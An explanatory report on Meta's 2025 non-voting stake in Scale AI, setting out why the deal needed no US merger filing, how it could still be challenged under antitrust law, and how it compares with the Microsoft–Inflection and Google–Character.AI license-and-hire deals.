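# Meta's 2025 stake in Scale AI and the dispute over deals that avoid merger review

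## What did Meta buy from Scale AI, and what happened to the company?

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data for AI developers. As part of the deal, Meta hired Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI effort. Critics say the deal was effectively an acquisition and that the companies structured it to avoid prior review by competition authorities. Meta calls it a "strategic partnership and investment", and Scale remains a separate company with its own management and customers.

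In a merger review, a competition authority examines a deal and can seek to block, change or undo it. The review is meant to stop companies from reducing competition by buying a rival or a supplier that rivals need. The worry with Scale, which supplies Meta's competitors, is that Meta could cut them off from Scale's services or use Scale to look into their operations. *Meta's $14.8B Scale AI deal seen as new test for AI partnerships* (2025), a Reuters story published by Daily Sabah, describes the deal as structured to avoid both problems. It adds that US regulators did not have to review the deal but could still investigate it.

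"Acqui-hire" originally meant the purchase of a company mainly for its staff. Journalists now also use it for license-and-hire deals, or "reverse acqui-hires", in which the buyer licenses a startup's technology and hires its founders and key people but leaves the company in existence. Microsoft did this with the chatbot developer Inflection AI in 2024, and Google did it with Character.AI. The Scale deal fits none of these labels neatly, because Meta bought shares and the companies announced no technology license. A broader term, "quasi-acquisition", describes a deal that gives the buyer much of what a takeover would, without buying the company. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) put the Scale deal in that category when they wrote to the two US antitrust agencies about "de facto mergers".

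Wang was a 19-year-old student when he and Lucy Guo started Scale in 2016. Its original business was data labeling, in which people annotate raw data with the information a model should learn from it. Scale's workers drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photos so that self-driving cars could better predict what was in front of them (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Chatbots created a new market, and by 2025 Scale was also paying lawyers, engineers and people with doctorates to produce material for training and testing language models.

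Scale's customers included Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, all of which compete with Meta in AI. According to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, developers that outsource this kind of work reveal unreleased model outputs, safety data, the rubrics for grading models, and product roadmaps.

### The terms

The companies announced the deal on June 12, 2025. Meta's shares give it a claim on Scale's value but no vote for its directors, and the lack of a vote also kept the purchase outside the US filing rules. Meta had been a Scale customer since 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), and it was among the new investors when Scale raised $1 billion in May 2024.

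Wang went to Meta to run a new "superintelligence" lab, which aims to build AI more capable than people. Meta needed the help. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Meta's Llama 4 model had been received coolly that spring and that the head of its AI research group had stepped down. Meta had released the lab's first model by late April 2026 (Meta, 2026).

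Wang also kept a seat on Scale's board. Two people familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that he would have "appropriate restrictions" on access to information, a phrase that doesn't specify what he could see. Directors ordinarily see a company's finances and its plans for its biggest accounts, so a bar on seeing customers' data would protect much less than a bar on taking part in any discussion of Meta's competitors.

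Scale had roughly 1,500 employees at the time, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Wang took about ten of them to Meta, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Microsoft, by contrast, hired most of Inflection's staff. If the Scale deal was a takeover in disguise, Meta mainly acquired one executive and a claim on the profits.

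Scale said that its employees and existing investors would share in the proceeds, so at least part of Meta's payment went to people who already owned the company rather than to funding its growth, the usual purpose of investing in a startup. For those owners, the deal worked much like a sale of part of their holdings, though Axios gives no breakdown of who received what.

Scale said the agreement would also "substantially expand" its business with Meta, and a Meta spokesperson told Axios that the two companies would do more work together producing data for AI models. Neither O'Brien nor Axios gives a figure for the added business. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer who replaced Wang as interim chief executive, told Bloomberg that Meta would get no "preferential access" and that Scale would treat it like any other customer.

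### The price

Reports differ on how much Meta paid. O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, gives $14.3 billion and attributes the accompanying valuation to Scale. Reuters reported $14.8 billion. Semafor's *Meta takes stake in AI firm in race to catch up* (2025) gave $14.9 billion the day before the announcement, and Axios reported "around $15 billion" from unnamed sources. Most likely, the higher figures came from people who knew of the talks, and some newsrooms kept using them after Scale gave its own number.

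Simple arithmetic supports the lower figure. If 49% of a company costs $14.3 billion, the whole is worth

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion,

and Scale said the deal valued it at "over $29 billion". At $14.8 billion the same sum gives $30.2 billion, which Scale would presumably have announced as over $30 billion.

In its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the quarter to June 30, 2025, Meta (2025) stated that it had acquired a "non-voting minority" of Scale's equity and recorded $13.79 billion "out of the total consideration" as an equity investment. If the total was $14.3 billion, about half a billion dollars paid for something other than shares. Meta did not itemize the rest in that note. It may have covered pay for the people who moved or an advance on data services, but these are guesses. Meta also reported spending $15.21 billion in cash on stakes in private companies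 over the half-year, but that figure covers other ventures as well as Scale.

Meta accounts for the stake under the measurement alternative, which means it records the investment at cost and changes the figure only if it judges that the stake has lost value or if a comparable share sale reveals a new price. Meta said it uses this method because it does not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. Accountants usually presume such influence once an investor holds 20% of the votes, and Meta holds none. However, this is Meta's judgment about its own investment, and it does not bind a competition authority.

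Investors had valued Scale at $13.8 billion in 2024, so Meta's price implied that its value had more than doubled in about a year. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that increase reflects Scale's business and how much reflects Meta's eagerness to hire Wang, because Meta paid for both in the same deal.

### What happened at Scale

On June 13, the day after the announcement, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had decided to cut ties with Scale over Meta's stake, and that other customers were considering pulling back. According to Sacra, Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, close to a quarter of the $870 million in revenue that Scale later reported for 2024. Less than a week after the Reuters report, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale.

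Scale responded that its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customers' data. Droege told employees and customers in a message that the company was independent and not "winding down", according to AllMind's *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal*.

On July 16, 2025, Scale cut 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors, according to OODA Loop's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In a memo that GovTech quotes, Droege wrote that "we ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year" and that this had produced too many layers and too much bureaucracy. He did not blame the Meta deal. He merged 16 teams in the generative AI division into five. Scale also said it would hire heavily later in the year for its enterprise and government businesses.

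By December 2025, some of the contractors who labeled data for Scale were unhappy. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* drew on internal correspondence and interviews with five current and former contractors, who described pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding sessions and less work, and said that people were leaving the platform. Because Scale had thousands of contractors, these interviews are better evidence that the discontent was real than that it was widespread. The article also reported that investors were significantly lowering their valuations of Scale. Two months later, the senators drew on this reporting in the letter that quotes one investor comparing the company to a "gutted fish".

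Scale's revenue is hard to reconcile with that image. The company told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion in 2025, up roughly 15% from the year before. That figure comes from Scale, and half of the year fell before the deal. The deal also promised more business from Meta, so total revenue could rise even while outside customers left. Even with those caveats, the figure indicates that Scale did not simply collapse in June.

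Droege's first priority as chief executive was to shift investment from data labeling to helping large organizations build AI applications for their own use. Early customers included Ernst & Young, Paramount, Cisco and parts of the US government. On July 30, 2026, Scale AI (2026) named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as permanent chief executive from August 10, and reported customer growth in both its data and applications businesses. Dina (2026) wrote in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that the choice of an enterprise-sales veteran showed Scale's direction, with applications on course to overtake data within 18 months.

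Scale's data business shrank again in December 2026. Business Insider first reported on December 3 that Scale had laid off staff in its frontier data team, which helps leading AI labs refine and evaluate their models. The layoffs affected dozens of people, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). A Scale spokesperson said the company was still investing in frontier data and was restructuring the team to meet the current needs of labs and enterprise customers. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves. If that is current, the break with those two customers was less complete than it looked in June 2025.

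Meta had not written down its investment in Scale as of March 31, 2026. In its filing for that quarter, Meta reported $624 million in cumulative impairments on all stakes of this type, the same total as before it bought into Scale. This is weak evidence of what Scale is worth, because under Meta's accounting method a stake can stay at cost for a long time while outside investors mark theirs down.

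### How much of this did the deal cause?

The senators tell one story in which Meta bought a stake in Scale, customers left, and the company declined. Some parts of that account are better supported than others.

Google's departure is the strongest case of a customer leaving because of Meta's stake. Reuters' sources tied the decision directly to the stake, the motive is obvious, and the timing is close to conclusive. A general change in the market doesn't explain why a customer with $200 million to spend would change its mind in the same week that a competitor bought half of its supplier. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that Google and OpenAI announced they would look for other labeling providers, which they would not need if they were bringing the work in-house. Business Insider also found rivals courting Scale's clients at the end of 2025, so there was still outside business to win, and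 Scale was losing it.

OpenAI is a much weaker example of a customer leaving because of the deal, though critics and analysts often mention it alongside Google. Sacra dates its withdrawal to shortly after the deal. But according to Fortune, OpenAI said it had already been winding down the work before Meta invested, and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. AllMind also reports that OpenAI confirmed the process was under way. The deal may have sped up a withdrawal that had already begun.

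The July layoffs probably resulted from both overhiring and the loss of Scale's biggest customer. Droege's explanation is plausible, since a company can easily overhire in a boom, but he also had good reason not to tell staff that the new 49% shareholder had driven that customer away. Demand had just dropped, and losing a large customer would turn a tolerable excess of staff into an urgent problem.

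Market changes explain more of Scale's later troubles than its earlier ones. Scale was built to supply labs with huge pools of generalists to label images and text. Labs now want smaller groups of verified experts for reasoning and safety work, as Sacra points out, and this shift would have hurt Scale under any owner. It may also explain some of the contractors' thinner workloads, though the loss of Google projects would explain them equally well. By late 2026 the biggest labs were doing more of their data work themselves, which Faisal cites as part of the background to the December layoffs. Meta was doing this too. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Meta had drafted its own elite engineers to label data, a year after paying $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale.

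## Why did the deal need no US merger filing, and can it still be challenged?

Meta did not have to notify the US authorities because its shares in Scale carry no vote. Federal law requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares before completing them, but it exempts non-voting shares at any price. The filing rules only determine which deals the authorities see in advance, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which share merger enforcement, can still investigate this one and challenge it in court.

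### What companies must report

The duty to file comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, which gives the agencies a chance to stop a harmful merger before it closes, since a merged company is hard to take apart. The Act covers purchases of "voting securities or assets". FTC rules also cover purchases that give the buyer control of an unincorporated business, such as a partnership or a limited liability company.

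The size of a purchase matters only if the purchase falls into one of those categories. In June 2025 the minimum size for filing was $126.4 million, according to Covington's *FTC Increases HSR Filing Thresholds and Fees* (2025). Deals above the minimum also had to meet a test based on the size of the two companies, unless they exceeded $505.8 million, the figure given in Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC's 2025 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds*. For a reportable deal, both companies file and then normally wait 30 days before closing. If either agency asks for more information in that time, the wait continues until the companies have supplied it, and usually for up to 30 days more.

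Meta's price was far above the minimum:

$14.3 billion ÷ $126.4 million ≈ 113.

The same stake would have needed a filing if it had carried ordinary voting rights, and it would probably have taken longer to buy. Meta announced the deal on June 12 and had recorded the investment by June 30, which is faster than the standard waiting period allows unless the agencies end it early.

The Act defines voting securities as those that entitle the holder to vote for directors, either now or after conversion into another kind of share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.1 Definitions*, buying convertible shares that carry no present vote is exempt from filing, but the buyer may have to file before converting them. So if Meta's shares are convertible, Meta could have to file later.

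FTC staff read the definition of voting securities literally. Someone asked them about a client who held non-voting preferred shares in a company and a contractual right to appoint five of its seven directors. Staff at the FTC (2012) agreed that the shares were not voting securities, because the client could not convert them into voting stock. Such informal answers don't bind the agency, but by that standard Wang's single seat on Scale's board makes no difference.

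The 49% figure mattered less than the headlines implied because Scale is a corporation, and the Act's filing requirement for corporations depends on voting shares. Meta could have bought 60% of Scale in non-voting shares without filing. A 50% threshold applies to unincorporated businesses, where control means a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the business dissolves. Staying below 50% may have helped Meta in other ways, for example by making it easier for Scale to tell customers that it was still independent.

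Hiring Wang and his colleagues did not trigger a filing either. The FTC office that runs the program does not treat hiring staff, even key staff, as a reportable purchase, according to *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an analysis by the corporate law firm HSF Kramer. The office takes the same view of non-exclusive licenses.

About half a billion dollars of the price is harder to classify because Meta did not record it as an equity investment. If that money had bought assets, such as an exclusive license to Scale's technology, it alone would have been about four times the filing threshold. Pay for the people who moved to Meta would not count toward the threshold, and no public information suggests that Meta bought assets.

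### The avoidance rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.90* (2010), the agencies disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing and apply the Act to the "substance of the transaction". In one of the regulation's examples, the owner of twenty separately incorporated hardware stores sells them all to one buyer through five $12 million contracts on five successive days. Each contract is too small to report, but the rule treats them as a single sale.

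To use the rule against Meta, the government would first have to show why Meta gave up voting rights. In a note on an earlier case, FTC staff explain that a deal structure is an avoidance device if the parties chose it for a benefit that came from avoiding or delaying a filing. If they chose it for an unrelated benefit, such as a lower tax bill, the structure is lawful even though it also removes the need to file.

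Meta had reason to move quickly because it was trying to catch up with its rivals and wanted Wang to start work. It also had reasons unrelated to the Act for giving up votes. Scale needed to persuade Google and other customers that Meta would not run it, and a stake without votes helped Meta keep Scale's results out of its own accounts. Public information cannot show which reason came first. Internal documents might, particularly if they included an early draft that gave Meta votes and a lawyer's message explaining why Meta had to give them up.

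Proving that Meta wanted to avoid review would not be enough, however. In an example from FTC staff, a buyer who deliberately keeps a purchase below the filing threshold to avoid review breaks no rule, because the deal is what it appears to be. The government would have to show that Meta, in substance, bought something that required a filing.

Toshiba's 2016 sale of its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon prompted the staff note. Toshiba, an electronics company, needed to book the sale before its financial year ended on March 31, which left no time for merger review. It sold Canon one non-voting share and a set of options for about $6 billion, and sold all of the voting shares to a newly created company for $900. That company would give up its ownership for a fixed fee, regardless of how the business did. Canon exercised its options that December, after review. According to the FTC, the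 government's complaint alleged that the scheme "had no purpose" except to complete the sale by the deadline and avoid the waiting period. The complaint also quoted the companies' admission that Canon could not have bought the voting shares in time.

Meta's deal is similar in that Meta also paid billions of dollars up front for nonvoting shares. But Scale's voting shareholders are more than placeholders, because they still own about half of the company's value and so have good reason to care how it performs. No report describes an option or side agreement that would give Meta their votes. HSF Kramer, which advises companies on deals and so has an interest in this reading, argues that license-and-hire deals generally fall outside the rule when they have real economic substance and involve no subterfuge. That reading fits the public facts here, but a hidden right to acquire votes would change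 the answer.

The government has rarely used the rule. HSF Kramer's history covers three cases in 1988, one in 1992 and the Canon case in 2019. The companies or investors settled all five, so judges have given little guidance on how far the rule reaches. In one of the 1988 cases, Donald Trump paid $750,000 over share purchases an investment bank made for him. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each. The FTC showed some continued interest in the rule in November 2025, when it warned the drug maker Novo Nordisk that its proposed purchase of Metsera looked like the Canon deal. Pfizer bought Metsera instead.

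Even a successful case would cost Meta little in fines. The maximum penalty in June 2025 was $53,088 a day, so a full year would come to

$53,088 × 365 ≈ $19.4 million.

A year of fines would be about 0.14% of the $14.3 billion Meta paid for its stake. Scale could also be fined, since both sides of a reportable deal have to file. Actual penalties can be much smaller than the maximum. In early 2025, Dykema's *FTC Increases Hart-Scott-Rodino Act Notification Thresholds, Filing Fees, and Civil Penalty Amounts* described a $5.6 million fine as record-setting. The buyer in that case had taken control of much of its target's daily business before the waiting period ended. A judge can also order the companies to file and grant other relief, which would matter more to Meta than the money.

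### Section 7 and minority stakes

The main US merger law, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, applies whether or not a deal had to be filed. It bans buying "any part of the stock or share capital" of a company, or any part of its assets, if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. This wording, quoted in Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026), makes no exception for non-voting shares. Under the HSR Act, an agency's failure to act on a deal also does not prevent a later case against the deal.

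The Supreme Court applied Section 7 to a minority stake in *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1957). Du Pont, a chemical company, had bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and it supplied the carmaker with paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949. The Court found that du Pont's shareholding, and not merit alone, had won it much of this business, and that this closed off a large part of the market to other suppliers. It ruled that the government could sue whenever a stake threatened competition, even thirty years after the purchase, and in 1961 it ordered du Pont to sell its shares.

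So a stake of less than half, in a company that is not a direct competitor, can still break the law long after the deal closes. But du Pont's shares carried votes, and Meta's do not. Section 7 also exempts shares bought solely for investment, if the buyer does not use them to reduce competition. Du Pont could not rely on that exemption. Meta would struggle to do so too, because in the same deal it hired Scale's chief executive and agreed to buy more of Scale's services.

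The agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines describe three dangers of partial ownership. The investor may influence the company's decisions, may compete less hard against a business whose profits it shares, or may gain access to sensitive information. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told staff in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, so they applied when Meta bought its stake. The guidelines do not bind judges, and revising them would not change Section 7.

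Because Meta is Scale's customer, most of the concern is about its influence over a supplier that its rivals also use. One theory is that Meta could make Scale cut those rivals off or serve them badly. Meta has no votes, so it can't order this, and Scale's other owners have little reason to agree to it. If Scale gave up a dollar of profit by turning Google away, Meta would bear 49 cents of the loss and might gain from Google's difficulties. The other shareholders would lose 51 cents and gain nothing, unless Meta made up their loss by giving Scale more business. That possibility matters because a supplier that has lost its largest customer depends more on those that remain.

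The theory also requires that rivals have no alternative to Scale. *If I Did It*, a blog post on the structure of the deal, cites estimates of Scale's market share at 5% to 15%, but argues that it is much higher among the leading AI labs. Google left Scale by choice and looked for other providers, which suggests that it had alternatives. Switching may still have hurt Google, and the post argues that the disruption alone was a victory for Meta. A court would want evidence that the disruption weakened competition in AI, not just that it inconvenienced Google.

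A better theory is that Meta could learn its rivals' secrets through Scale, since Wang sits on Scale's board while running a competing lab at Meta. The reported restrictions on his access, whatever they cover, don't remove his knowledge of what he learned as Scale's chief executive before June 2025. But there is no public evidence that Meta received anyone's confidential information, and customers who leave Scale stop giving it new material.

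*If I Did It* makes the fullest case that the deal gives Meta control of Scale. It treats the stake, the hiring, Wang's board seat and a priority license to Scale's data services as one acquisition, and says the FTC could challenge their combined effect. The approach is sound, since a court would look at the whole arrangement. But no public source confirms the license, and Scale's management denied that Meta would get preferential access. The post also relies entirely on news reports and acknowledges that the FTC has never challenged a pure transfer of staff. Without the license, Meta gets one restricted board seat out of several, about ten hires and a share of the profits. That gives it some influence over Scale, but well short of control unless Meta also holds veto or information rights that nobody has reported.

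David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, told Reuters in a story carried by Daily Sabah that Meta was smart to take a non-voting minority stake. He said this gives Meta "a lot of protection if someone comes after them", though the FTC might still want to review the agreement. The lack of voting rights helps most against a claim that Meta controls Scale. It helps less against a claim about information, which can pass through a director whatever kind of shares the investor owns.

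Anyone bringing a Section 7 case would also have to show probable harm in a particular market. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* noted that Meta was not seen as close to leading in AI. If the deal helped a lagging company catch up, it might have increased competition.

If the government won, a court could order Meta to sell its shares, which would be fairly simple because Scale has remained a separate company, but it could not make Wang return to Scale. A settlement might be milder. *If I Did It* cites a 2007 case in which the FTC required two investment firms, Carlyle and Riverstone, to make a stake in a pipeline company passive and to set up barriers to information sharing. Meta's stake already has no votes, so similar terms would mostly affect Wang's board seat.

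### Wang's two roles

Section 8 of the Clayton Act limits when one person can serve as a director or officer of two competing companies. It is meant to keep rivals from coordinating through a shared director or officer. In 2025 it applied if each company had more than $51.38 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits and at least $5.138 million in sales that competed with the other's, according to Mondaq's *2025 Adjustments to HSR Act Thresholds*.

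Wang is a director of Scale, but leading a lab at Meta does not automatically make him an officer there, because Section 8 counts only officers whom the board elects or chooses. The larger problem for a Section 8 case is that Meta and Scale are mainly customer and supplier. Meta now has some of its own engineers labeling data, but this in-house work produces no competing sales. The most likely area of competition is AI applications for businesses, which Scale has made its priority.

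Even there, an exception would probably protect Wang. Section 8 does not apply if the competing sales of either company are less than 2% of its total sales. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164.5 billion, almost all of it from advertising, so the exception would apply unless Meta had roughly $3.3 billion a year in sales that compete with Scale's, which is more than three times Scale's entire revenue. If the exception did not apply, Wang could fix the problem by leaving Scale's board, without any change to Meta's stake.

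### How the agencies have responded

Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation the day after the announcement, and the FTC declined to comment. No authority is publicly known to have investigated the deal since then, but one may have, because the agencies usually keep their inquiries confidential. A lawsuit would be public, though, and Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reported that US enforcers had not yet brought an action against any of the AI industry's license-and-hire deals, despite the FTC's growing interest in them.

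William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman who directs the competition law center at George Washington University, told Reuters in June 2025 that President Trump's antitrust officials did not want to regulate how AI develops but were suspicious of large technology platforms. He expected them to "keep looking carefully at what the firms do" without necessarily stepping in. Goodwin's account of the following year fits that prediction. It says that large AI deals that secured data or other inputs drew limited scrutiny and no enforcement.

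The FTC was already suing Meta over two much older purchases, Instagram and WhatsApp, claiming that Meta had used them to maintain an illegal monopoly in personal social networking. On November 18, 2025, after a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that it competes with TikTok and YouTube and has no monopoly. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the timing was critical because the judge required proof of current monopoly power, and past power was not enough.

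The ruling does not clear the Scale deal, which involves a different market. The government also has less to prove under Section 7, where it can win by showing that a purchase may substantially reduce competition, whether or not the buyer has a monopoly. But the case shows the risk of waiting to sue, because in a fast-moving industry the market may have changed a lot by the time a court examines it.

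The FTC filed its notice of appeal on January 20, 2026. It argues that the judge should have assessed Meta's power as of the date of the lawsuit, according to *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026). Meta replied in August that posts from friends now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (MediaPost, 2026). In early October the FTC was still asking the appeals court in Washington to revive the case.

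## What did the Microsoft–Inflection and Google–Character.AI deals establish?

In the UK, the Microsoft–Inflection deal established that hiring nearly all of a startup's staff can count as a merger, even if the hiring company never buys the startup. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers there, reached that conclusion in September 2024 but cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. German and EU officials also thought Microsoft had in effect taken Inflection over, but neither could take the case further. In the United States, news organizations reported an inquiry into each deal, and neither has led to a public decision.

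### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build AI products. In May 2023 it released Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted as an emotionally intelligent companion. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money.

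On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new consumer AI division, with Simonyan as chief scientist. It also hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024).

The CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), lists four agreements that came with the hiring. Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive license to its intellectual property. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft also enlarged Inflection's credit line and loosened the limits on how Inflection could spend the money. It agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection temporarily for technical support.

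The CMA removed the prices from the published version. Press reports in March 2024 put the total at about $650 million, most of it for the license.

### Why the CMA treated the hiring as a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". This means that two "enterprises" must come under common ownership or control, and the deal must pass one of several size tests. If the deal has already closed, the CMA normally has four months from the date it closed or became public, whichever is later, to send it for an in-depth investigation.

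The statute defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. An enterprise need not be a company, so Microsoft could acquire one even though Inflection remained a separate legal entity.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets". The leading case on that point is the UK Supreme Court's 2015 SeaFrance judgment, which concerned Eurotunnel's purchase of ships and other assets from a ferry operator that had stopped trading. Under the judgment, a buyer acquires an enterprise rather than bare assets if, because the assets had already worked together in one business, it gets more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring people separately.

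The CMA applied this test to people. It reasoned that because AI products go out of date quickly, the team developing them is the core of the business, and the intellectual property loses its value without that team. By hiring the team together, Microsoft gained shared know-how, established projects and settled ways of working that it could not have gained by recruiting engineers one at a time, and the team could start at once on its chatbot, Copilot. The team also continued to develop consumer AI at Microsoft, which met the CMA's requirement for "economic continuity" between the old business and the new.

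The CMA's decision went further than it had to, stating that the core team and its know-how would have been enough without the license, which only reinforced the conclusion. Its December 2025 guidance describes the case more cautiously, citing the team, its know-how "and the accompanying licensing arrangements" as sufficient. A future buyer that hires a whole team without taking a license could rely on that difference.

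### Microsoft's objections

Microsoft stressed that each employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually. No offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. The CMA replied that this didn't change the economic reality that the core team had moved. It also noted that Microsoft had made the waiver from Inflection a precondition for the job offers. The CMA's argument is hard to rebut, since a company that is only recruiting doesn't usually pay its competitor's shareholders first.

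Microsoft also argued that it needed the license only to protect its new staff from lawsuits, and that Inflection still owned Pi and was free to develop or license its technology. Inflection did have those rights on paper, but its new employees needed help from the people who had left, which is why the deal included transition services. In August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on free use of Pi while it built up its business with companies, which Microsoft cited as further evidence that Pi's future still lay with Inflection.

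A better argument was that Inflection's consumer and business products formed a single "AI studio", which Microsoft had not continued. The CMA found that most of the staff had worked on Pi and that the business side was still at an early stage. Because part of a business can be an enterprise, the CMA needed to show only that the consumer work had continued.

The size test was the most fragile step. Inflection's UK revenue was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used the "share of supply" test. For that, the two businesses together must supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal must add to the share. The CMA chose visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Copilot and Pi each had 5% at most, so together they could not have had more than

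5% + 5% = 10%.

The CMA calculated a combined share of 60% to 70% by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it influence over OpenAI. Microsoft objected that it had gained no share, because no Pi users had moved to it. The CMA replied that Pi's traffic just before the deal was the best measure of what Microsoft had acquired.

Counting ChatGPT has some basis, because the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft acknowledged its influence over OpenAI during a separate inquiry. Even without such a step, the CMA could now review deals by many large buyers under a newer "hybrid test". The test is met if one party has at least 33% of the supply of any good or service in the UK and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and another party has some connection to the UK.

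### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA then found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition in either consumer chatbots or foundation models. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK visits, and its traffic was barely growing while many rivals gained users. Inflection thought that emotional intelligence set Pi apart, but most competitors knew little about it, and several said that other chatbots had similar abilities. Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors in its internal documents but rarely mentioned Inflection. In foundation models, one potential business customer could not name anything that made Inflection stand out.

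The CMA found that the team was valuable enough to count as a business, but that it had no strong capacity to innovate compared with its rivals. These findings are compatible, because talented people can have a product that few people use. The CMA did consider whether Inflection might have become a stronger competitor, but there is little evidence for judging that when a company is young and has few users. Regulators using the same approach would probably clear many similar deals, because large companies often make them when a startup is struggling.

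### Germany, the EU and the FTC

The EU came close to reviewing Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The European Commission (2024) considered that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and foundation models, and that this amounted to a "concentration", the EU term for a merger. The deal was too small for automatic EU review, so the Commission invited member states to refer it, and seven did. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, viewed Inflection more favorably than the CMA did and was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer.

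On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test maker GRAIL. It held that a country cannot refer a merger to the European Commission if the country has no power to review that merger itself. All seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission made no decision.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then examined the deal and concluded that the hiring and the license together amounted to a de facto takeover, which German merger law covers (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). Until recently, the authority had not thought that it could address direct hiring, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*. The price exceeded the €400 million threshold above which Germany can review purchases of companies with little revenue. But the acquired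 company must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few users there, so the Bundeskartellamt closed the case.

In June 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its Inflection deal to avoid a merger filing. The FTC has announced no result, and Goodwin's update indicates that no case had followed by mid-2026.

These outcomes carry different weight as precedents. The CMA issued a formal decision under UK law, and it now cites the published reasons in its guidance. No court has tested that decision, however, and Microsoft had little reason to appeal after winning clearance. At this first stage, the CMA also needed to believe only that a merger situation "is or may be" present. German and EU officials stated their views while closing their cases. Companies can use those statements to anticipate how officials will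 treat similar deals, but the statements carry less legal weight than the CMA's decision. A US inquiry that ends without action settles no question of US law, because it produces no ruling for a judge to follow.

### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI runs a service where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it after leaving Google, where they had worked on language models. In August 2024 both returned to Google with about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, and Google took a non-exclusive license to the company's language-model technology. The Wall Street Journal later put the price at $2.7 billion.

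Character.AI used the money to buy out its investors at a reported valuation of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times its value in 2023, so for them the deal worked like a sale of the company. Little changed for users at first, because the chatbot service stayed with Character.AI under an interim chief executive, Dominic Perella. By October 2024, the company had stopped training its own large models. Perella told the Financial Times that training them had become too expensive.

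Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the DOJ was examining whether Google had structured its Character.AI deal to avoid merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage. Google responded that it owned no part of Character.AI, which remained a separate company. The DOJ has not announced an outcome.

No authority has ruled on whether Google's deal with Character.AI was a merger, and the CMA's reasoning on Inflection does not give an easy answer. Character.AI kept its product, its users and most of its staff, but the people who built its models left for Google, and it then stopped developing models. If model development was "part of the activities" of the business, Google may have acquired an enterprise even though it hired less than a quarter of the staff.

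### The three deals compared

| | Microsoft–Inflection (March 2024) | Google–Character.AI (August 2024) | Meta–Scale (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity bought | None; Microsoft was already an investor | None | 49%, non-voting |
| License | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive | None announced |
| Staff who moved | Almost all of about 70 | About 30 of 130, plus the founders | About 10 of 1,500, plus Wang |
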